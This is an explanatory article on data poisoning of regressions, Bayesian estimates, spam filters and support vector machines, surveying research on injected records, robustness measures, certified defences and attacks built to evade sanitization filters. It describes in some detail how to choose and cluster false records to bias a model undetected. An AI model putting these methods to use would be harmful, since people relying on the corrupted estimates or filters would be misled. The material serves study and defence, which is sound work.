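# Data poisoning of statistical models: how injected records bias regressions, Bayesian networks and other probabilistic models

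## What it means to poison a statistical model

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of the data used to fit a model so that the model serves the attacker. The simplest method is record injection, in which the attacker adds false records and leaves the genuine ones unchanged. Most research on poisoning concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse et al., 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, found that most of this research deals with images. But false records can also bias the results of models used to estimate a quantity, learn which variables depend on which, or update a belief.

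Analysts rarely collect every record themselves, which gives attackers a chance to inject false ones. Kim (2026), in *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation*, describes treatment studies that pool data from hospitals, registries, contractors and brokers. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, give the example of industrial plants, which tend to buy their sensors from a few suppliers, so an intruder who can take over one sensor can take over many with little extra effort. In *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (2026), which concerns averages computed from users' reports, the attacker may buy fake accounts.

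### Records, parameters and fitting

Suppose a health office wants to know how long patients wait at a clinic. It has 100 records, each giving one patient's wait in minutes, and the average is 50. In richer data, a record is a whole row with fields such as age, diagnosis, treatment and outcome. A statistical model describes how such records arise but leaves some numbers, called parameters, unspecified. This example needs only one parameter, the typical wait θ.

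Fitting means choosing θ from the records. One method chooses the θ with the least loss, which is the sum of the penalties for the gap between θ and each record. This gives the mean if the penalty is the squared gap, or the median (the middle record in sorted order) if the penalty is the size of the gap. Another method, maximum likelihood, chooses the θ that would have made the observed records most probable. The likelihood is the probability of the records as a function of θ, and if waits scatter around θ in a bell curve, maximizing it also gives the mean. Statisticians call least-loss estimates M-estimators, and *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (Marusic, Avella Medina and Rush, 2025) explains that maximum likelihood is a special case.

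A Bayesian analyst ends with a distribution over θ instead of a single number. The analyst starts with a prior, which spreads belief over the possible values of θ before any data arrive, then multiplies it by the likelihood and rescales the product to sum to one, which gives the posterior. If the prior for the clinic is a bell curve centred on 40 minutes with a standard deviation of 10, and the analyst assumes that individual waits have a standard deviation of 20, then after the 100 records the posterior centres on 49.6 minutes, with a standard deviation of 1.96 minutes.

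### What the attacker chooses

Poisoning happens before or during fitting. Altering an input to a finished model is called evasion, as when a spammer respells a few words so that an existing filter lets the message through. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, and the US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, both make this distinction. A plain estimate, such as the clinic's average wait, takes no later input, so only poisoning is possible.

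The attacker may add, delete or change records. Kim's attacker can only add them. Naveiro, Caballero and Maroñas (2026), in *Steering Bayesian Inference and Decisions through Data Poisoning*, study an attacker who deletes and copies records. They give each record a whole-number weight (0 removes it, 1 keeps it, 3 leaves three copies). They cap the total number of deletions and extra copies, as well as the number of copies of any one record. Changing a record does more damage than adding one, because it also removes a genuine value. Changing a 0-minute wait to 100 minutes raises the clinic's average by one minute, while adding a new 100-minute wait raises it by about half a minute.

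The budget is the largest number of records that the attacker may touch. Under injection, the contamination fraction ε is the number of false records divided by the total number of records, including the false ones, so adding five false records to 100 genuine ones makes ε about 4.8%. Kim restricts the attacker to a catalogue of plausible records, caps how many can come from one contributor or site, and argues that nobody can interpret a budget without knowing those limits and the fitting procedure.

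Attackers also differ in their goals. An indiscriminate attacker wants to make the model worse in general. In *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy*, for example, the attacker tries to maximise the total error over a list of averages, regardless of which ones are wrong. A targeted attacker wants the model to support a particular conclusion, such as that a coefficient is negative or a drug is effective. *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (2020) adds a second distinction that applies to both kinds of attacker. Some maximise an objective and accept whatever model results, while others choose the model they want and then look for records that bring the analyst's fit close to it.

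Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the data, the model and the fitting method. This is often unrealistic, but researchers assume it because a defence that holds against such an attacker also holds against weaker ones. An attacker with limited knowledge can gather similar data, fit a stand-in model and design an attack against that. Cinà and colleagues report that such attacks often work on the real model too. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues consider another kind of partial knowledge, in which the attacker knows the data and the model but not the defence.

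Timing matters when records arrive in a stream and the analyst updates the result along the way. *Certified Corruption Budgets* (2026) classifies attackers by what they know when they act. A "predictable" attacker chooses a false value before the genuine one appears, and anyone who only inserts records is this kind of attacker. A value-dependent attacker sees each genuine value before deciding whether to replace it. An offline attacker sees the entire sequence, including future values, before changing anything. All three can adjust to the results published so far, which an attacker who poisons a single batch cannot do.

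### One problem inside another

The attacker picks records, but what the attacker wants is a certain fitted model, and the analyst does the fitting. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues write this down in the form usual in the literature, as a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation:

Choose the false records D′, within the allowed set, to maximise A(θ̂),

where θ̂ is the θ that minimises L(D ∪ D′, θ).

Here D is the genuine data, L is the analyst's loss and A is the attacker's objective, which can be anything computable from the fitted parameters. In an indiscriminate attack, the objective is typically the error on clean records not used in the fitting. In a targeted attack, it is typically the error on a few chosen cases or the size of one coefficient. The formulation assumes that the analyst fits the model to every record, including the injected ones.

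Solving the attacker's optimization problem can take a lot of computation, since the model must be refitted for every candidate set of false records. The usual shortcut relies on the slope of the loss being zero at the fitted parameters. If the attacker changes one false record slightly, the parameters must shift enough to bring the slope back to zero, which determines how fast they move as the record changes. The attacker moves the record in whichever direction raises A fastest, refits the model, and repeats. The step that takes the most computation is inverting the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which has one row for every parameter. Attackers can place their records one at a time, in small groups or all together. If they place them one at a time, they must account for the records already in place.

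None of this machinery is necessary for the clinic's mean. The fitted θ̂ is the total of all waits divided by their number, so an attacker who wants waits to look long would do best to inject the largest value the office will accept.

If the office accepts any value, one false record is enough to distort the mean badly. The 100 genuine waits total 5,000 minutes, so adding a false wait of 5,000 minutes doubles the total and raises the mean from 50 to 99. If the two middle records of the original hundred are both 50, the median stays at 50 whether the false wait is 5,000 minutes or 51. The Bayesian estimate is distorted about as badly as the mean, with the posterior's centre jumping from 49.6 to 96.8. The analyst also becomes very slightly more confident in this wrong estimate, because the calculation treats every record as further information and the posterior's standard deviation falls from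 1.96 to 1.95.

If the office rejects any wait outside the range from 0 to 100 minutes, five injected records can add at most 500 minutes, so the mean can rise to at most 5,500/105, or 52.4, a shift of 2.4. This limit holds for any choice of five records, so it is a simple example of a certificate, a proved bound on what any attack within a stated budget can do. The range check is a crude form of sanitization, the removal of suspicious records before or during fitting. Switching to the median would be robust estimation, which keeps every record but changes the fitting method to limit the harm hostile records can do.

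In general, adding k false records of value v to n genuine ones with mean m shifts the mean by k(v − m)/(n + k), or ε(v − m). The number of false records needed for a given shift therefore depends on how extreme a record can be and still get in, and on the number of genuine records. Raising the clinic's mean to 60 with waits of 100 takes 25 false records. An attacker who worries about detection can use more records with less extreme values. Ten waits of 75 raise the mean by 2.3, nearly as much as five of 100, and look far more ordinary. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues expect real attackers to do this, since an analyst who notices the attack may discard the whole dataset.

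### Contamination, influence and breakdown

Statisticians had a theory of bad records long before anyone spoke of poisoning. *Propagation of outliers in multivariate data* (2009) traces its basic model to John Tukey in 1962 and Peter Huber in 1964. In Huber's version the data come from a mixture,

(1 − ε)P + εQ,

where P is the genuine distribution and Q is any distribution at all. Picture a biased coin for each record: with probability 1 − ε the record comes from P, otherwise from Q. Q may be as malicious as one likes, but the false records are independent of one another and of the genuine ones, and ε fixes only their average number.

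*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines two stronger adversaries. An oblivious adversary chooses which share of the sample to corrupt, and how, before seeing it, but can coordinate the false records. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first and then alters any fraction ε of it. *Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) describes the adaptive adversary as also knowing the true model and the algorithm, which makes it the statistical equivalent of a white-box attacker. At the clinic, such an attacker would read the records and overwrite the shortest waits.

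The influence function measures how far an estimate moves per unit of weight placed on one value. Write T(F) for the estimate computed from a distribution F, and mix into F a small weight ε on a single value x. The influence of x is the change in T divided by ε, in the limit as ε shrinks to zero. For the mean, the influence is x − m, which has no upper limit. The false wait of 5,000 has an influence of 4,950, which at a weight of 1/101 produces the 49-minute jump already seen. For the median, the influence is 1/(2f) if x is above the median and −1/(2f) if x is below it, however far away x is, where f is the density of genuine records at the median. Marusic and colleagues recall that for M-estimators generally, influence is proportional to the slope of the loss at the record. The slope of squared loss grows without limit, so the influence does too. Huber proposed a loss that is squared for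 small gaps and linear for large ones, so its slope levels off, and so does the influence of any one record.

Influence describes the effect of a small amount of contamination. For larger amounts, the relevant measure is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of contaminated records that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. If the attacker overwrites records, the mean of n records has a breakdown point of 1/n, because a single bad value is enough. The median has a breakdown point of one half. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022), a paper on insurers' reserves, uses this contrast to introduce the idea. One half is also the highest breakdown point one can hope for, because once false records are the majority, the data give no way to tell that the minority are genuine. Marusic and colleagues extend the idea to posteriors and find a breakdown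 point of one half for convex losses of limited slope under an uninformative prior. These results are for a single location parameter. With many parameters, limited influence no longer guarantees such a high breakdown point.

The breakdown point is a rather poor guide to poisoning, because an attacker seldom needs an infinite error. If waits are confined to the range from 0 to 100, the mean never breaks down in this sense, yet 25 false records raise it by ten minutes. The median is not always safe either, despite its breakdown point of one half. Suppose 50 patients waited 10 minutes and 50 waited 90. The mean and the median are both 50, taking the median as the midpoint of the two middle records. A single added wait of 90 raises the median to 90 and the mean by only 0.4. No genuine records lie near the middle, so the density f in the formula above is zero there and the influence has no limit.

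Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, define a more useful measure, the smallest fraction of records that someone must change to move an estimate by a stated amount η. As η grows without limit, this becomes the classical breakdown point. They also compute the largest shift that changing m records can cause, and they extend the approach to hypothesis tests by finding how many records must change to turn a rejection into an acceptance or the reverse. These measures are much closer to what a targeted attacker would want to know. However, their definition lets the attacker overwrite records with any value, and a range check like the clinic's would raise the number of records needed.

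### Chosen records and random errors

All data contain mistakes, but a method that copes with them won't necessarily cope with attacks. Diochnos gives two reasons to distinguish random noise from poisoning. A poisoner chooses which records to corrupt, while noise affects records by chance. The poisoner also knows in advance how much of the data they can corrupt and can plan the attack accordingly, whereas noise arises record by record as the data are generated.

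In the clinic example, suppose the five extra records are typing errors, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. They pull the mean in different directions and mostly cancel, so it typically moves by about 0.6 minutes, up or down. Five records chosen by an attacker move it by 2.4 minutes in the direction the attacker wants. The gap widens as more records are added, because the effect of random errors grows roughly as the square root of their number, while the effect of chosen records grows in proportion to their number as long as they remain a small share of the data.

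Collecting more data reduces random error but may not reduce the effect of poisoning. If the office collects 10,000 records and the attacker adds 500, the shift is still 2.4 minutes. But the standard error of the mean, the usual measure of its uncertainty, drops from 2 minutes to 0.2, so the shift now equals about twelve standard errors instead of about one. If the attacker can add only five records, the shift shrinks to 0.025 minutes and hardly matters. Whether an attacker controls a fixed number of records or a fixed share of them is therefore one of the first things to ask about any claimed attack.

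Many estimates of treatment effects use "doubly robust" methods, which combine a model of who receives the treatment with a model of the outcome. Given enough data, these methods estimate the effect correctly even if one of the two models is wrong. Kim points out that this protects against the analyst's own modelling errors, not against records that someone has selected to change the estimate.

### When the product is an estimate

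A poisoned classifier makes mistakes that can be counted. NIST notes that attacks which degrade a classifier's overall performance usually show up in standard measures such as accuracy. A regression used for prediction also has a test error, which many attacks on regressions target. But when analysts estimate the average wait, the effect of a drug, or whether one variable in a network directly influences another, they have no known correct answer to check the estimate against. Setting aside part of the data as a check does not help much either, because a random portion of a poisoned dataset contains false records at about the same rate as the rest.

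So the harm is a wrong belief and whatever people do because of it. Often a small error is enough to change what they do. If the health office investigates any clinic whose average wait exceeds 52 minutes, five false records of 100 minutes each are enough to trigger an investigation, but four are not. Naveiro and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian decisions. A Bayesian decision maker picks the action with the highest expected benefit under the posterior, so an attacker only has to change which of two actions has the higher expected benefit and need not otherwise alter the posterior. Naveiro and colleagues add that an analyst can run the same calculation as an audit, to learn how few records would change a decision.

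Nearly all the evidence about data poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers poison a dataset themselves and measure the result. NIST calls poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, because it requires some control over the training process, and lists only a few documented cases. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day. Around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, near-identical variants of one ransomware family so that it would misclassify the family. All three systems learned continuously from data sent by outsiders, and none was a regression, a posterior or a treatment-effect estimate. Attacks on such estimates may be rare, or they may be hard to notice because a biased estimate has no error rate that would reveal the bias. Published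 evidence is insufficient to tell which explanation is right.

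## Poisoning classifiers: a spam filter and the support vector machine

A classifier's errors can be counted, so we can measure how much damage a given number of false records does. Two early targets, a spam filter and the support vector machine, are simple enough to follow step by step.

### How SpamBayes scores a message

Anyone can add a record to a spam filter's training data by sending an email. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes this way, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes learns from messages labelled spam or legitimate, and sorts new mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. In the scenario they studied, an organisation retrains the filter every week or so on all the mail its staff receive. The attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little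 control over its headers. The organisation always labels the attacker's messages as spam, so every label in the poisoned data is correct.

SpamBayes gives each word w a score:

P(w) = r_S / (r_S + r_H)

Here r_S is the share of spam training messages that contain w, and r_H is the share of legitimate training messages that contain it. A word found only in spam scores 1, and a word found only in legitimate mail scores 0.

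In a training set of 1,000 spam and 1,000 legitimate messages, a word that occurs in five legitimate messages and no spam has a score of 0. If the attacker sends 20 messages containing the word, r_S becomes 20/1,020, or 0.0196, while r_H stays at 5/1,000, or 0.005, so the score rises to 0.0196/0.0246, or about 0.80. Five messages would raise it to 0.50. But if the word occurs in 200 legitimate messages, 20 injected ones raise its score only to 0.09. The number of messages the attacker must send depends on how many of the original messages contain the word, and most words occur in few of them.

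SpamBayes then pulls the score towards a default value x, to avoid trusting words it has rarely seen:

f(w) = s/(s + N(w))·x + N(w)/(s + N(w))·P(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages containing w, and s sets the strength of the pull. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, the attack raises the rare word's score in the example from 0.08 to 0.79. The smoothing barely helps, because the injected messages also count as evidence.

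To score a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and ignoring any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised for pooling independent significance tests. For n words,

H = 1 − F(−2 Σ log f(w)),

S = 1 − F(−2 Σ log(1 − f(w))),

I = (1 + H − S)/2,

where F is the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. The result I lies between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as unsure in between. Suppose a legitimate message has ten telling words, all like the rare word above. Before the attack, with each word at 0.08, the message scores almost exactly 0. Afterwards, with each at 0.79, it scores about 0.97 and goes into the spam folder.

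### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Adding a word to an attack message does not change any other word's score, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. So the attacker's best message contains every word that the victim's legitimate mail might use. If the attacker knows only the language of that mail, the closest practical approximation is a whole dictionary.

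Nelson and colleagues tested this on a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the archive of the energy company Enron. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words. Another used the 90,000 most common words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups, and made the filter misfile more legitimate mail because the list included slang and common misspellings. With 101 attack messages built from the Usenet list, about 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. The attack hardly changes how the filter treats spam, but a user who keeps losing real mail will probably switch the filter off, which lets the spam through too.

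The 1% figure somewhat understates the size of the attack because it counts messages rather than words. Each attack message contains tens of thousands of words, and Nelson and colleagues point out that 204 Usenet messages, 2% of the training set, contain about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on message length would be a simple way to hinder the attack, though an attacker could respond by sending only the most useful words.

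In the focused attack, the attacker tries to keep the victim from seeing one particular message. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to block a competitor's bid. The contractor sends spam containing words that the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competitor, its products and its staff. The researchers picked 20 legitimate messages as targets and let the attacker guess each word of a target with a fixed probability. They added 300 attack messages to a mailbox of 5,000 (the paper gives this as 16%, but it is 6%). When the attacker guessed only 30% of the words, the classification changed for 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified 32% of the targets.

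The attack works even when the attacker guesses only some of the words, because the guessed words' spam scores rise a lot while the other words' scores fall only slightly. Those scores fall because the extra spam messages make each unguessed word a little rarer in spam as a whole.

### Reject on Negative Impact

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), which tests how a message affects the filter's errors. The analyst draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from the existing pool, trains the filter on the 20 with and without the new message, and compares the errors on the 50. The analyst repeats this with five separate draws, averages the change in errors, and discards the message if the average increase is too large.

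The researchers tested the method on seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each, and on 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8 per trial, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between these two values catches every attack message and rejects no ordinary spam.

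The gap is not very wide, though, and it comes from one small experiment. Ordinary spam can look harmful too when the filter has only 20 other messages to learn from. But the test needs small training sets, because a single message has a visible effect among 21 and usually none among 10,001. Each candidate needs five extra rounds of training and testing, so screening 10,000 messages takes 50,000 rounds. That is practical for word counts, but less so for a model that takes minutes to fit. The test also judges messages one at a time, so an attacker could presumably spread the words over many messages that each do little harm.

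RONI failed against the focused attack because that attack damages the classification of a message that has not arrived yet, and nothing in the validation set resembles it. More computing would not have helped, since an analyst can only measure harm to the kinds of record they already have. Researchers have since adapted RONI to learned Bayesian networks.

The paper also tests choosing the two cut-offs afresh from the poisoned data. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail alike, so new cut-offs might still separate them. With this change the filter never marked legitimate mail as spam, but it put almost all the spam into the unsure category, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the mailbox.

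### Attempts on Gmail's filter

One way attackers have tried to poison Gmail's filter is through its users' reports. *The War Against Spam* (Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, 2007) explains that Google keeps statistics on how much spam each sender produces, based partly on users clicking "Report Spam" and "Not Spam", and that its learned rules rely heavily on the same reports. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes how the most advanced spammer groups reported huge amounts of their own spam as not spam. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

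These attackers wanted the opposite of what the dictionary attack achieves, and they could supply false labels, which Nelson and colleagues assumed their attacker could not do. Taylor and colleagues mention that many users hardly ever look in their spam folder, so honest "Not Spam" reports are scarce, and the attackers may have had little genuine evidence to outweigh.

Bursztein counts attempts but gives no figure for how much spam got through. The recommended countermeasures are to limit how much of the training data any small group of users or internet addresses can supply, to compare each new classifier with the previous one on the same traffic, and to keep a trusted set of messages that a new classifier must get right before launch. The first measure directly restricts how much training data an attacker can poison, although Bursztein also describes a busy black market in accounts and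 addresses that exists largely to get around such limits.

### One false record against a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with a straight boundary. Suppose messages have a single feature, with values 1, 2 and 3 for three legitimate messages and 7, 8 and 9 for three spam messages. Any boundary between 3 and 7 would separate them. The SVM places it at 5, because that leaves the widest possible gap on both sides. The gap is called the margin, and the records at its edges, here 3 and 7, are the support vectors. The other records don't affect the boundary, so moving the 9 to 20 changes nothing. But adding one false record at 6 with the label "legitimate" shifts the boundary to 6.5.

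With many features, the SVM computes w·x + b for a record x, where w holds one weight per feature, and predicts the class from the sign. Real classes usually overlap, so the SVM allows records inside the margin or on the wrong side, but penalises them with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)), where the label y is +1 or −1. The loss is zero for a record outside the margin on the correct side, and otherwise grows in proportion to the record's distance from that edge of the margin. Training minimises the sum of these losses plus a penalty on large weights, known as regularization.

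In the solution, each record i has a coefficient αᵢ. This is zero for records safely outside the margin, C (a constant the analyst chooses) for records inside it or on the wrong side, and something in between for records exactly on its edge. The weights are w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ. C limits a false record's coefficient but not its x, so a false record placed far enough away can still move the boundary a long way.

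*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) shows how an attacker can find where to put one false record to do the most harm. The method uses the two-level problem and the step-by-step climb described earlier, and the attacker's objective is to maximize the hinge loss on a separate validation sample. The attacker copies a genuine record, gives it the other class's label, and adjusts the copy until further steps barely increase the loss.

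To find the direction of each step, the attacker works out how the SVM solution changes when the false record moves slightly. The coefficients and b must change so that records on the edge of the margin stay there and the coefficients multiplied by their labels still sum to zero. These two conditions give a set of linear equations for the changes. The equations are valid only while no record passes from one of the three groups (outside the margin, on its edge, inside it) to another, so the steps have to be tiny. If the false record moves outside the margin on the side that matches its false label, its coefficient drops to zero and the climb stalls. Even a successful climb may end at a local peak rather than the most damaging point. With a straight boundary, the damage keeps growing with distance, so Biggio and colleagues stopped the record when it had moved too far from the real data.

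They tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained SVMs to tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, using 100 training images for each pair. In the runs they illustrate, a single false image raised the error rate from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%. The mislabelled image that the attack started from had a much smaller effect before it was altered. In the pictures, the attack straightens the bottom of a mislabelled 7 until it looks like a 1, and rounds the lower part of a 9 towards an 8.

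One record in 101 is about 1% of the data, so this is a strong result for such a small attack. However, 100 images are very few for 784 features, and Biggio and colleagues report that results varied a lot between random samples. They also note that their attacker chooses the label, which may not be possible when trusted people do the labelling. More importantly, nobody was checking the data for odd records.

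### A bound on what gets past a filter

The obvious response is to sanitize the data, and *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) examines what sanitization can guarantee. The analyst finds the average record, or centroid, of each class and discards records too far from their own centroid. The "sphere" rule measures ordinary distance, while the "slab" rule measures distance only along the line joining the two centroids, since that is the direction in which the classes differ. The analyst then trains an SVM on the remaining records.

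Testing this against known attacks would leave open the possibility of a cleverer one. Steinhardt and colleagues instead bound every attack at once. For any model θ, define

U(θ) = (average loss of θ on the clean records) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any record the filter permits).

In this paper and the later ones on the same datasets, ε is the number of false records per genuine one, so 3% poison means three false records for every 100 genuine. The analyst chooses the model with the smallest total loss on the poisoned data, so that total cannot exceed the total for θ, which is at most U(θ). Because losses are never negative, the fitted model's loss on the clean records alone cannot exceed U(θ) either. For example, if some model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 on any permitted record, then 3% poison cannot raise the analyst's loss on the clean data above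 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11.

Any θ gives a valid bound, and the aim is to find the lowest one. The algorithm finds the permitted record that the current θ handles worst, adjusts θ to handle it better, and repeats. The records it finds make up a real attack. If the damage from this attack is close to the bound, no other attack can do much more damage.

The certificate depends on the assumptions that the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data, and that the filter does not remove so many genuine records that it changes the model. The calculation also needs the clean data, which an analyst who suspects poisoning does not have. Steinhardt and colleagues present the certificate as a way to assess a defence at the design stage, on datasets known to be clean.

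They first gave the analyst the true centroids, which the attacker could not influence. On MNIST-1-7 (13,007 images of ones and sevens) and Dogfish (1,800 photographs of dogs and fish), no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with 30% poison, and the certified limits were 7% and 10%. On IMDB (25,000 film reviews that the classifier sorts into positive and negative), however, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%.

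In practice, an analyst has to estimate the centroids from data that may include the false records. With up to 5% poison, MNIST-1-7 and Dogfish were still safe. With 30% poison, the error on MNIST-1-7 rose to 40%. The attacker used some of the poison to move a centroid, which rotated the slab and let in records that the original filter would have rejected.

### False records that look normal

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, the same three researchers (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested attacks against five filters, each set to discard the most suspicious 5% of each class. Two were the sphere and slab rules. The other three removed, respectively, records far from their nearest neighbours, records that a model trained on all the data fitted badly, and records that did not fit the main patterns of variation in the data. An attack counted as a success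 only if it did serious damage against all five. The attacker could add at most 3% poison, but knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure.

Existing attacks failed this test. The new ones passed it, mostly because they kept the false records together. A record far from all genuine data does not look isolated if there are several copies of it. Training also shifts the model toward fitting a cluster, so the cluster's loss stays low. Koh and colleagues proved that clustering does not limit the attacker if the set of permitted records is fixed and convex (meaning that any point between two permitted points is also permitted). An attacker who can produce an SVM with scattered false records can then produce the same one with copies of just two records, one in each class. Deleting exact duplicates does not help much, because the attacker can add some random noise to each copy.

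Clustering the false records does not get them past the sphere and slab rules, because a small share of false records barely moves the centroids. The attacker instead searches only among positions that these rules allow. One method uses the gradient climb of Biggio and colleagues and moves the record back inside the permitted region after each step.

A faster method starts from the model the attacker wants the analyst to learn, which Koh and colleagues call the decoy. The decoy should make many errors on new data but still fit the clean training data fairly well, because otherwise a small amount of poison could not produce it. The attacker finds candidates by training on the clean data plus some mislabelled test records. The analyst will learn the decoy only if the slope of the total loss there is zero. The clean records contribute a known slope, so the attacker needs permitted false records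 whose slopes cancel it. The attacker can also require each false record to have a low loss under the decoy, so that it does not stand out after training. On a dataset of Enron emails, this method took 27 seconds to reach an error of 17%, while the gradient climb took 286 minutes.

The damage varied a great deal from one dataset to another. These are the highest error rates that Koh and colleagues report at 3% poison with the filters in place:

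| Dataset | Training records | Features | Error on clean data | Error with 3% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1-7 | 13,007 | 784 | 0.7% | little change |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 1.3% | 8% |
| Enron spam | 4,137 | 5,116 | 2.9% | 24% |
| IMDB reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 11.9% | 29% |

The title's claim that the attacks "break" sanitization is true for the two text datasets. It does not contradict the earlier certificates, because MNIST-1-7, the dataset with the strongest guarantee, remained hard to attack. The second paper refutes the idea that poison must look odd to do harm. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022), which proposes a different defence, makes the same criticism of filters that expect false records to lie far from clean ones.

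In these experiments, stronger regularization generally made the attacks more damaging under the sphere rule, even though it limits how much any one record can change the model. Koh and colleagues think that a more constrained model has more trouble fitting both the false and the genuine records, and ends up fitting the genuine ones badly.

The attacks still got past four of the five filters when the analyst used a different loss function from the one the attacker expected, or stopped training early. The fifth filter, which removes badly fitted records, did much better because the false records fitted the model the attacker expected rather than the one the analyst trained. Analysts therefore have some reason to keep their exact fitting procedure private, but it would be unwise to rely on that alone.

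### Why well-separated classes resist

Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran the best available attacks on seven datasets without the sanitization filters. At 3% poison, the error of an SVM rose by more than 30 percentage points on Enron and about 9 on Dogfish. It rose by less than 4 points on the two digit datasets, MNIST-1-7 and sixes against nines, so their robustness did not depend on sanitization.

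The error on clean data doesn't predict which datasets are vulnerable. Suya and colleagues made an easier version of Enron by removing the 3% of records nearest the boundary. It had the lowest clean error of the seven datasets but was still among the most vulnerable. Adult, a census dataset, had the highest clean error, and the attacks hardly affected it.

They found that the damage depends on how far apart the classes are relative to the spread within each class, and on how much room the attacker has to place false records. Both quantities are measured along the direction the classifier uses to tell the classes apart. They proved the result for classes that follow bell curves and derived upper limits on the damage for more general data.

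A small calculation shows the effect of the separation between classes. Suppose that two equally common classes follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and that an attacker shifts the boundary by one unit from its proper place midway between them. If the centres are six units apart, the error rises from about 0.1% to 1.1%. If they are two units apart, it rises from 16% to 26%. The same shift adds about ten times as much error when the centres are closer, because many more genuine records lie near the boundary. The shift is probably also harder to achieve when the centres are six units apart, since genuine records tend to keep the boundary from coming too close to them.

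An attacker tends to have more room when records have more features. Suppose a record has d features that vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary genuine record then lies about √d from its centroid, so a sphere rule must allow at least that distance or it will discard much of the real data. A genuine record's distance is spread over all the features, but an attacker can place a record that far away in a single direction, which for 10,000 features means 100 standard deviations. The slab rule restricts only one direction. Steinhardt and colleagues give essentially this explanation for IMDB, saying that its many irrelevant words enlarge the permitted region without moving the classes further apart.

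Choosing better features can therefore be a defence. In *NeurIPS 2023*, a blog post about the work, the same team report that classifiers using an image network's outputs as features became harder to poison when they trained the network for longer.

### Changing a single prediction

Good separation protects a classifier's average performance, but an attacker who cares about only one prediction, such as the decision on one loan application, may need far fewer records. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) studied the smallest number of training labels that an attacker must change before a linear classifier can give a chosen record a chosen label. Their attacker cannot add records or alter features, and does not know how the analyst trains the model. In one of their examples, a classifier can label a handwritten 0 as a 4 after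 changes to two labels in a training set of more than a thousand.

They proved that finding this smallest number is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Instead, they calculate a lower and an upper limit. For the lower limit, they divide the training data into small parts, find the smallest number for each part and add these numbers up. The sum can't exceed the true number for the whole dataset, because a set of changes that works for the whole dataset must also work within each part. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the target record with the desired label, train a classifier and check that it gives the target that label. They then count how many of the original training labels differ from the classifier's predictions. This count is an upper limit because changing those labels would make the data match the classifier.

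The two limits are often far apart. On a census dataset with 80,136 training records, the average lower limit was 87 changes and the average upper limit was 2,542. Across 15 datasets, the average upper limit ranged from under 1% to about 32% of the training labels. The average lower limit was close to zero on most of them, which gives the analyst almost no assurance. For some individual records in the census data, though, the lower limit exceeded 500.

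The upper limit doesn't guarantee that an attack will succeed. Some linear classifier fits the changed data and gives the attacker's answer, but the analyst's training procedure may pick a different one. When Gupta and colleagues made the changes and retrained, the target received the desired label more than 90% of the time on eight datasets, but only 17% of the time on one dataset of handwritten digits. The count also includes records that no linear boundary could classify correctly even before the attack, so a high count may reflect a poor fit instead of resistance to poisoning.

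Suya and colleagues describe a more general but unproven rule for targeted attacks, the Lethal Dose Conjecture. Under this rule, a dataset of N records can tolerate a number of poisoned records roughly proportional to N/n, where n is the number of clean records that the most efficient learner needs to get the target right. If 100 clean records are enough to learn the answer, a dataset of 10,000 should tolerate about 100 false ones. If the case is so unusual that learning it takes 5,000 clean records, two false ones may be enough to corrupt the answer. The rule is hard to apply in practice because n is usually unknown.

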